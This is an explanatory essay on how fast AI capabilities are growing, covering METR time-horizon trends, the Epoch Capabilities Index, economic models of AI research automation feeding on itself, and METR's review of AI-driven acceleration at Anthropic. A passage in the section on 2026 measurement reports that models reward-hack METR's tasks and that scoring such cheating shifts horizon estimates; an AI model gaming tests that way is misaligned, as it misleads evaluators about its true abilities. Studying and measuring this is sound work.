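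The essay's author predicts that the recent pace will slow in 2026 or 2027 as the catch-up in reinforcement learning compute ends. One commenter pointed out that the 80% horizon had already returned to its earlier slope after o3. The methods behind the fast growth may also have become useful only at a certain scale. Epoch AI suggests that training GPT-2 to reason would probably have wasted compute, although the same idea worked well on much larger models.

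Algorithmic progress sped up in 2024 and 2025, but compute was growing steadily then, so those years don't show whether better algorithms can make up for slower compute growth. The closest evidence is Epoch AI's observation in 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. But developers still had more compute for experiments each year, and a slowdown in total compute growth would affect experiments too.

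## The case that automating AI research makes progress feed on itself

Past gains in algorithms came from human researchers, who had more compute for experiments each year. AI systems now do part of this research. Unlike people, they become more capable and cheaper to run as algorithms improve, so each gain adds to the labour available for finding the next one. This feedback could make time horizons grow faster only briefly, or for as long as other inputs keep growing, or by more with each round. Which of these happens depends largely on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

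### The loop, link by link

The loop begins when a capable model takes on research work, such as writing and debugging the code for experiments. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider the end point, a system that can do every task in AI research. Training a model takes far more compute than running it, so they estimate that a developer with enough chips to train a frontier model in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it on the same chips, and millions within a few years. The first such systems might be slow, but even if a copy has to compute for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand experts.

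Until AI research is fully automated, the tasks that only humans can do slow down the rest. But as AI takes over other tasks, people can concentrate on the ones that remain. If AI does 95% of the work, researchers can put 20 times as much effort into the other 5%.

More research labour improves algorithms faster, but less than proportionally, because people or AI systems working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work and share a limited amount of compute for experiments. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a median assumption that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 23%.

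Developers then use the better algorithms to train the next model. Whitfill and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.454, which implies that doubling training efficiency would make the time horizon 37% longer. The new model is a better researcher, and if the algorithms also reduced the compute needed to run it, the same chips can run more copies of it.

### Three possible outcomes

Suppose AI tools permanently double researchers' productivity and then stop improving. Algorithms improve faster at first, but researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so growth returns to its old rate. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calibration that doubling research effort eventually doubles the efficiency of algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the tools eventually put algorithms about seven and a half months ahead of the old trend, and the lead then stays constant. Time horizons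 end up 37% longer, which puts them about three months ahead. This level effect is surprisingly small for a permanent doubling of productivity.

AI's contribution to research has to keep growing for the growth rate to stay higher. If AI makes total research effort grow ninefold a year instead of threefold, algorithms also improve ninefold a year for as long as that continues.

In the third case, every improvement in algorithms raises their growth rate, even if the numbers of human researchers and chips stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. They avoid the more common term "recursive self-improvement", which two of them discuss in a note for METR. Some writers use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback that causes superexponential growth or works without humans.

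The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even with full automation, progress slows if improvements get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them.

### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Eth and Davidson illustrate the condition with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, software is efficient enough to run two copies of the researcher on the same hardware. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two copies write them in a month and a half. If every doubling takes 50% more papers than the one before, each takes three quarters as long as the last, and the number of copies becomes infinite after eight months. If every doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the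 one before, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing.

The general version extends the research equation that Whitfill and colleagues used:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (L^α × E^(1−α))^λ

A now stands for the quality of all software, including training data and scaffolds. L is research labour, E is experiment compute, and α is the weight of labour relative to compute. λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. As before, a higher β means ideas get harder to find more quickly.

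Davidson and Houlden keep E constant and let AI do all the research. They measure software by the labour it supplies, so a doubling is any improvement worth as much as running twice as many copies. L is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λα − β)

Growth speeds up if λα is greater than β, which is the same as

r = λα/β > 1

Here r is the number of times software doubles when the total research labour that has gone into it doubles. Once AI does the research, each doubling of software also doubles the supply of research labour, so progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1. Each doubling of software takes 2^(β(1−r)) times as long as the one before.

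If β is 1 and r is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings then fit into about 7.7 times the duration of the first, unless a limit intervenes. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month:

| r | β | Change in doubling time | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
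| 0.8 | 1 | 15% longer each time | 20 months | 101 months |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 4% longer each time | 12 months | 28 months |
| 1 | any | none | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.25 | 3% shorter each time | 8.6 months | 14.7 months |
| 1.2 | 1 | 13% shorter each time | 5.8 months | 7.2 months |

So r determines whether progress accelerates, but β strongly affects how sharply it does. The median values that Davidson and Houlden chose imply a β of 0.25, at which infinitely many doublings would take, in total, 29 times as long as the first.

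Progress can also be fast for a while with r below 1. Ignoring duplicated work, Eth and Davidson calculate that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about 30-fold in the first year.

### Estimating r from human research

No developer has yet handed all of its research to AI, so Eth and Davidson looked at how many times software doubled when human research effort doubled (r). They consider image recognition the most relevant field with such data. From 2012 to 2022, the compute needed to train an image recognition system to a given accuracy halved about every nine months. Epoch AI compared this with growth in the number of people publishing in the field and estimated a median r of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4.

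Epoch AI's central estimates of r for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These fields are less similar to language models, but the estimates show that r can be above or below 1.

Eth and Davidson raised their best guess for current AI to between 1 and 4 because the efficiency data leave out new capabilities and most gains after pretraining. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world where hardware stays constant, and put the chance of accelerating progress in that world at 30% to 60%.

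Davidson and Houlden start from the same 1.4 and show each adjustment:

| Adjustment | Median r afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| None (training efficiency in image recognition) | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
| Gains after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger hardware on which to find new easy gains | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

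They treat values from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible, which gives a chance of about 60% that r is above 1.

The adjustments are far larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1. The adjustment for more capable models, which doubles the estimate, rests on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the other percentage changes give 0.6 instead of 1.2. The fall from 3 to 1.7 comes from replacing Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time for image recognition with OpenAI's estimate of 16 months. Without that step, the result is 2.1. The data therefore don't settle whether progress would accelerate, and 1.2 is better read as a value close to 1 that could fall on either side of it.

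### A large jump and a small acceleration

Full automation would also speed up research immediately, before any feedback. Davidson and Houlden define it as replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. With their median values, the extra copies make progress 2.8 times as fast. Faster thinking multiplies this by another 5.5, a larger factor because it doesn't lead to duplicated work. Together, they make progress about 15 times as fast. After comparing this with surveys of researchers and other estimates, Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 for the speed-up, with a median of 8.

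They also assume that software can improve by only 6 to 16 more factors of ten. They assume that training the first fully automated researchers takes 10^28 operations, and they put a human's lifetime of learning at roughly 10^24, so about four of these factors would bring training down to the human level. The rest is a guess about how much more efficiently than the human brain software could learn. As software approaches the limit, r falls steadily to zero.

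If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 only a sixth of the way to the limit. With median values throughout, the pace of progress peaks about 15% above its starting value and then declines. Software still improves about as much in the first year as it recently did in six years, but almost all of that comes from the initial eightfold jump. Acceleration contributes much more if r starts well above 1 and the limit is far away.

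Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so they count six years of software progress as three years of overall AI progress. They estimate about a 60% chance that at least three years of overall progress would fit into one year, and a 20% chance that at least ten years would. If time horizons double every seven months, three years of progress is about five doublings. Fitting that progress into one year would mean horizons double about every 2.3 months during that year, with hardware held constant.

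### Several feedback effects at once

Full automation of AI research may be years away, but feedback can begin before then. Cunningham and colleagues developed a way to measure its strength while humans still do much of the research. They draw AI progress as a network in which an arrow leads from each input to what it produces. Each arrow has an elasticity, and multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the strength of that loop. If the loops that lead from algorithms back to the discovery of better algorithms have a combined strength above 1, progress accelerates even if outside inputs don't grow.

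One feedback loop occurs in all research, because existing knowledge affects how easy it is to find more. Studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors estimate its strength at well below 1, so steady progress in those industries requires ever more research effort. In the loop specific to AI, which the paper calls the core feedback loop, better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help with research.

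Algorithms that make models cheaper to run create another feedback loop, because a developer can run more AI researchers on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is currently weak. In METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Spending on human researchers kept producing gains for longer.

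There are also economic loops. More capable models earn more money, which pays for the chips and data that make the next models more capable. This clearly happens inside AI companies already, even if AI has little effect on the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues leave these loops out of their calibration, partly because they expect them to work more slowly.

### A rough calibration

For the core loop, the condition is a product of three factors:

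return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort, both on a logarithmic scale. They assume that efficiency and effort each triple every year, so the return is 1. For the third factor, they use 6.5, the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index against the logarithm of compute. At that slope, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points to the index.

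The middle factor, the extra research effort from one more index point, must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that threshold, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points, which doubles research effort, which in turn doubles efficiency again.

To estimate the actual value, the researchers compared two Anthropic models 16 points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI gave engineers no measurable help at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of 9% per point. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and labour is only one part of research effort. They conclude that feedback was not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

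Feedback below the threshold can still raise the growth rate considerably. At 9% per point, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency leads to another 0.56 doublings, which lead to another 0.32, and so on, for a total of 2.3. If human staff and compute keep growing as before and the feedback keeps this strength, algorithmic efficiency eventually doubles 2.3 times as often as it would without feedback. If the true gain in productivity was twofold, it doubles 1.4 times as often. The faster growth would last only as long as human staff and compute kept growing.

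The conclusion that feedback is below the threshold also depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and research effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate.

The index has recently grown by about 15 points a year, but that doesn't show which figure is right. Threefold yearly progress in algorithms and fourfold growth in training compute would add 16 points a year, while tenfold progress with no growth in compute would add 15. The second combination is plausible, because Epoch AI noted in 2026 that training compute had barely grown over the previous year.

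The return from each additional point has probably also risen. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The 9% is an average over 16 points, so the latest points may have added more. If productivity had doubled over the last five points, for example, each of them would have added about 15%, which is close to the threshold.

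The calibration also leaves out that OpenAI increased the share of its research compute used for AI coding 100-fold in the first half of 2026. Research effort may therefore have been growing much faster than threefold a year. If algorithmic progress did not speed up to match, the return to research is lower than 1 and the threshold is higher. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" in their note for METR.

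### What could weaken the loop

Feedback can be strong enough at one time and too weak later. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, because AI will help with some parts of research much more than others. Suppose training consists of two processes with equal costs, and AI makes only one of them a thousand times cheaper. Total cost falls by just under half, and progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process too.

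Some improvements also have a low limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, making it more efficient can at most double its speed. AI is likely to help most where results take little time and compute to check, as with the speed of a program, and less with new architectures, which take a lot of both to test.

Other inputs may run short. AI researchers may need more compute for experiments than developers can supply, and better models may need more data. Cleaning up pretraining data looks like a one-time gain, but AI systems might help build training environments, which would strengthen the loop.

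Another limit is that much algorithmic progress helps only at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found. In the extreme case, automated researchers could discover excellent algorithms and gain nothing until someone built the computers to use them. Cunningham and colleagues counter that researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because growing compute made such methods worth looking for. If compute were fixed, automated researchers would have a reason to look for methods that work at the existing scale.

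The loop may also fail to improve models broadly, because it needs only models that are good at AI research. These could get better at making algorithms efficient without improving much at other work. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities like these are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. Narrow progress could still lead to broader gains, for instance if a system discovered how to learn new tasks from very few examples.

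In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham write that they don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### How the loop would appear in time horizons

On METR's logarithmic chart, self-sustaining acceleration would look like a line that keeps bending upwards. At first, it would be hard to distinguish from a temporary boost, a lasting rise in the growth rate or a one-time gain from agent training. To identify the cause, forecasters need both time-horizon data and direct evidence of how much research AI systems do.

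The effect would also be delayed, because research gains lengthen horizons only once developers build them into a model. Better scaffolds and short rounds of training can reach users quickly, but improvements to pretraining have to wait for the next large training run. Eth and Davidson note that the most powerful systems take several months to train.

Suppose AI doubles the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, from 3.5-fold to 12-fold a year, while training compute keeps growing fourfold a year. With the elasticity from Whitfill and colleagues, time horizons then double every 4.7 months instead of every seven. If the first model to benefit appears six months after research speeds up, horizons are 50% above the old trend about 15 months after the speedup and twice the old trend after about 21 months. A twofold difference is well within the uncertainty of METR's estimate for a single model,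 so forecasters would need estimates for several models to be confident that growth had sped up.

A much stronger effect would be visible sooner. If algorithmic progress became eight times as fast, horizons would double every 1.6 months and reach twice the old trend about two months after the first model to benefit. Training time would then become a limit, because developers would have to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs instead of making models more capable. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first run takes two months and each later run takes 10% less time than the last, an unlimited number of runs would take 20 months in total. If each run takes 25% less time, the total would be eight months. When Davidson and Houlden added this constraint to their simulation, the results barely changed.

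Cunningham and colleagues expect feedback to show up first in work that is easy to check. METR's original tasks are easy to check, so horizons on them might start growing faster before other measures of AI progress do. A steeper trend on those tasks could therefore be an early sign of the feedback loop.

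## Has the growth rate already risen, and on which tasks?

Time horizons on METR's tasks have grown faster since 2024, and growth in a broader index of AI capabilities sped up the same year. The evidence for another rise in the growth rate in 2026 is much weaker, partly because the best models became too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. Both measures rely mostly on tasks that a program can score. Horizons are far shorter on real research work, and whether they are growing as fast depends on the success rate used to define them.

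### Doubling times by period

In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and refitted the trend. The table gives METR's doubling times, with confidence intervals where METR published them.

| Models released | Original task set | Enlarged task set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
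| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Horizons grow 3.6-fold a year with a doubling time of 196 days, and 17-fold with a doubling time of 89 days. For the longest period, METR reused its old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them.

Later start dates give shorter doubling times, but the choice of start date exaggerates the difference. METR's values for single models show why:

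| From | To | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, February 2019 (2 seconds) | GPT-4, March 2023 (3.5 minutes) | 222 days |
| GPT-4, March 2023 (3.5 minutes) | GPT-4o, May 2024 (5 minutes) | about 830 days |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 (5 minutes) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (60 minutes) | 80 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (60 minutes) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 (320 minutes) | 113 days |

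Horizons hardly grew in the 14 months after GPT-4, and a trend line that starts in 2024 begins near the end of this slow period. From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, horizons doubled every 93 days, close to METR's figure of 89 days. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, they doubled every 151 days, so some of the growth since 2024 may have made up for the slow period before it. But catching up doesn't explain the whole change, because 151 days is much shorter than the doubling time of 222 days from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

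The difference between 80 and 113 days is within measurement error. In its note on the limits of the metric, METR puts the usual error in a single model's horizon at a factor of about two in either direction. If one of the two horizons in the last row were off by that much, the doubling time could be anywhere from 80 to 193 days.

### New tasks, estimated times and a correction

The new tasks made the trend steeper by lowering the horizons of old models and raising those of new ones. The horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320. From that version of GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time is 147 days on the old tasks and 116 on the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so reflect a slightly different trend.

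METR also moved its tests to different software, but this had little effect. On the new tasks, o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

A more serious weakness is that METR measured human working times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, pointed out that a systematic error in these estimates would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. If the long tasks really take half as long as METR thinks, correcting the error would remove at most about one of the six doublings between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, and the doubling time would rise from 93 days to 112.

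In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that pulls fitted values away from extremes. According to METR's note on modelling assumptions, the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The January doubling times don't include this correction. If it lowered only the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, by the full 20%, the 93-day doubling time would become 99 days. A twofold error in the long tasks as well would raise it to about 120 days, still far from the old pace.

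### Why the trend became hard to read in 2026

METR can put an upper limit on a model's horizon only if its task set includes tasks that the model usually fails. By early 2026, few such tasks were left, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), reports that the hardest tasks took humans about 30 hours and that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved an earlier estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

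The next record was even harder to measure. METR gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing The Decoder, gives the interval as 8.5 to 55 hours and notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take humans 16 hours or more. Mythos Preview appeared about four and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. The doubling time between the two models was between 40 and 200 days, depending on where in the interval Mythos Preview's true horizon lies. That range includes both METR's long-run pace and a pace more than twice as fast as the one since 2024.

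Cheating makes the estimates less certain too. Before publishing a horizon, METR searches the model's attempts for reward hacking, and several reviewers decide how to score the suspicious ones. Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of these decisions can change the horizon substantially. In June 2026, METR gave three different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each based on a different way of scoring cheating, and did not consider them robust.

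Horizons measured at 80% success have moved erratically, though they may avoid the problem because models still fail many of the long tasks at that standard. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's 80% horizon was 27 minutes on the old task set, about the same as for older models, although its 50% horizon was a record. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about an hour, and the technology writer Ramez Naam gives a figure of four hours for Mythos Preview, released two months later. By this measure, progress seemed to stall in late 2025, and then the horizon doubled twice in two months.

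Some of this comes from METR's use of a two-parameter curve. When a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve can flatten and the 80% horizon can fall. The model may then seem less reliable on short tasks even though it did no worse on them.

Longer tasks solve the problem of the upper limit, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more. Lee also doubts that METR could easily find experienced programmers willing to spend weeks on one task.

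### The November 2026 update

On 20 November, METR published results on longer tasks in a report by Kinniment and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier chart.

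These readings suggest that the fast growth continued in 2026 but did not speed up further. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. As a rough check, horizons rose from 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which came out a little over nine months later. That is 2.9 doublings, or one about every 97 days, compared with one every 93 days from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5. However, the two horizons were measured on different task sets, and the change of method could hide a moderate rise or fall in the growth rate.

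### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a second measure

METR's trend can be checked against the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a much wider set of benchmarks. The index's best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. Epoch AI found this to be 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year.

Converting index points into horizons requires an exchange rate. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the score rose from 125.8 to 150, and the 50% horizon on the enlarged task set rose from 3.5 minutes to 214. That is 24.2 points for 5.9 doublings, or about 4 points each. In Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the rule of thumb is 5 points per doubling for the 80% horizon. The two rates imply these doubling times:

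| Points per doubling | At 8 points a year | At 15 points a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6 months | 3.2 months |
| 5 | 7.5 months | 4 months |

Both rows match METR's record well, with doubling times of about seven months before 2024 and three to four months since. The match is partly built in, because the exchange rate comes from models on METR's chart. But the index provides separate evidence that progress nearly doubled in speed and that the change came in 2024.

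The number of index points that corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon is uncertain. METR's interval for GPT-5's horizon runs from 117 to 480 minutes, which alone allows anything from 3.4 to 4.8 points per doubling. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on the index, 17 points more than GPT-5. Its horizon should be 68 hours at 4 points per doubling, or 38 hours at 5 points. The second figure is closer to the working week that METR reportedly found.

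The relation also depends on what a model is good at. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared Epoch AI's index with the version Anthropic uses internally. His best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's version contains more agentic and coding tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on the top scores in Epoch AI's. Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index but was roughly on trend on Epoch AI's. The Epoch AI result was an outside estimate converted from Anthropic's own scores, so the two results are not independent. Still, a model that improves mainly at coding could gain more on METR's tasks than its index score suggests.

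### Does a 50% success rate on tidy tasks flatter the trend?

After METR published its result for Mythos Preview, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and that METR's chart covers only software work and doesn't measure reliable performance. He also attributed much of the recent progress to tools around the model, such as programs that run and check code.

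Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too unrealistic to show much about real work. He relies partly on METR's own list of differences between the tasks and real work. A program scores every task, which leaves less room for judgement. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone and rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and its mistakes seldom have lasting consequences.

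METR accepts much of this. Agents did worse on messier tasks in its original study, and in later work they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it. METR also notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Measuring 99% horizons would require about 300 varied tasks for each range of lengths, almost all of them free of errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

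These objections mostly concern the level of the horizon, not its growth rate. METR compared different kinds of work and found that horizons also grew exponentially in other domains, but from different starting points. Horizons were similar for mathematics and 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen.

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can score, as METR's are, so time horizons on METR's tasks may grow faster than on other work. METR says that avoiding this bias would require more realistic training tasks than those AI companies build for themselves.

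The November report tested some work that depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a large gap in performance on such work, but not whether the gap is widening, because earlier models did not take the same tests.

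### Horizons on real research work

Naam uses data from inside AI companies to argue that the gap is widening. OpenAI and Google have published how often their agents succeed on research tasks of different lengths. Naam calculates that the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Horizons predicted from index scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

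Part of that gap comes from the prediction. Thirty-three times 16 minutes is almost nine hours, but Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours on METR's chart. That is 15 times OpenAI's figure, although OpenAI's agents in October may have used better models. Familiarity with the work explains another part. In tests by Kwa and colleagues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on jobs from METR's own code, so a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might take a METR contractor one to five hours.

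Naam also claims that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two ranges of task length, which allow a partial test of this claim. The horizons in the table come from fitting METR's curve to those two rates, using the geometric mean of each range (2.8 and 5.7 hours) as the task length.

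| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon from the fitted curve | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon from the fitted curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, fairly close to the pace on METR's tasks. The fast growth is clear even without fitting a curve, since agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours in October than on tasks half as long in March. Horizons at those success rates therefore more than doubled in seven months. The 80% horizon grew by only about 30%, which supports Naam's reading at that success rate.

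His conclusion about AI progress in general therefore goes too far. The 80% horizon is also less certain than the 50% horizon, because it is much shorter than the shortest tasks in the table. If agents had succeeded on 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 50% horizon would hardly have changed, but the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16.

The 50% horizon can grow quickly while the 80% horizon grows slowly if many failures have little to do with task length. Suppose one request in five is too unclear for the agent, or needs a tool that doesn't work. The agent's success rate then cannot exceed 80% at any task length. Better models would still complete more of the long tasks, so the 50% horizon would grow, but the 80% horizon would stay close to zero. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such cases, but he had to estimate how common they are.

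Success rates also vary greatly by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Tasks in these categories may differ in length as well as difficulty, and either could affect the success rates.

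OpenAI's record also has weaknesses. The company estimated both the success rates and the human working times, and researchers may change which tasks they give agents as they learn what agents can do. True progress was faster than the table shows if researchers now give agents harder work, and slower if they have learned to avoid requests that fail.

Horizons on real work are thus much shorter than on METR's tasks. In October, the gap at 50% success was about 18-fold, taking METR's result for GPT-6 Astra as 40 hours. Kwa and colleagues found a 5- to 18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers. Familiarity might therefore explain nearly all of the gap if its effect is at the upper end of that range, or a little over half on a logarithmic scale if it is at the lower end. OpenAI's data don't show how much of the gap is due to familiarity and how much to messiness.

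### Can timing identify the cause?

The change in 2024 is well supported. It appears on both METR's tasks and Epoch AI's index, and none of the known measurement errors is large enough to remove it. Its timing fits agent training only loosely. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024, eight months before the release of o1, which Lee calls OpenAI's first reasoning model. That date is an estimate, and developers may have used some of the same methods before o1. But they were also training models to reason, letting them write more before answering, and improving their data, all within about a year, so a chart of horizons against release dates cannot separate the effects. The similar horizons in mathematics, which needs little practice with tools, suggest that training in reasoning also contributed.

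Neither METR's November figures nor Epoch AI's index shows a clear further rise in 2026. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged growth rate. The slope becomes steeper only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models, scored on the company's own index.

Todd considered four explanations for the jump: chance, an unusually large increase in training compute, agents learning general skills that carry over to ever longer tasks, and faster research with the help of AI. He found chance and compute the most plausible, partly because Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. If Anthropic cannot keep increasing model size at that pace, the increase would be a level effect, a one-time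 gain that leaves the later growth rate unchanged. Of the four explanations, only general skills would mean that agent training had lastingly raised the growth rate.

The no-CoT time horizon, which measures how long a task a model can complete without writing out any reasoning, also grew unexpectedly fast in 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, though the estimate is uncertain because the model solved nearly all of the tasks. The researchers had earlier forecast, from data up to April 2026, that such horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Agent training mainly gives a model practice at working through many steps, and these tasks allow no written steps, so a larger or better pretrained model would explain the gain at least as well as agent training.

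## How much does AI already speed up AI research?

METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, mostly because the company's researchers use AI. METR based the estimate on 11 weeks of access to internal data, and outsiders can check only part of it. Other evidence includes productivity trials, staff surveys and companies' counts of how much research AI does. None of these sources directly measures the research speed-up, which is how many times faster capabilities improve because AI helps with research.

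### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and METR did so from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Zvi, who quotes METR's report at length, METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, counts of code changes, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews with key Anthropic staff. The interviews did not cover particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic turned down a few requests for data.

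METR published its conclusions on 5 November. It accepts no payment from AI companies for its work, although they give it access to their models and free use of them, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains. The main figures differ in how METR arrived at them:

| Conclusion | Figure | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth of Anthropic's index scores since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Statistical estimate |
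| Improvement on well-specified tasks in October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About twice as fast, plausibly 1.3 to 3 times | Judgement from all the evidence |
| Share of the current acceleration that comes from using AI | About 80% | Judgement, with high uncertainty |

METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also includes benchmarks that are not public.

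Anthropic gave an acceleration of 1.7 in the system card, or technical description, of Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, labeled Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in METR's report.

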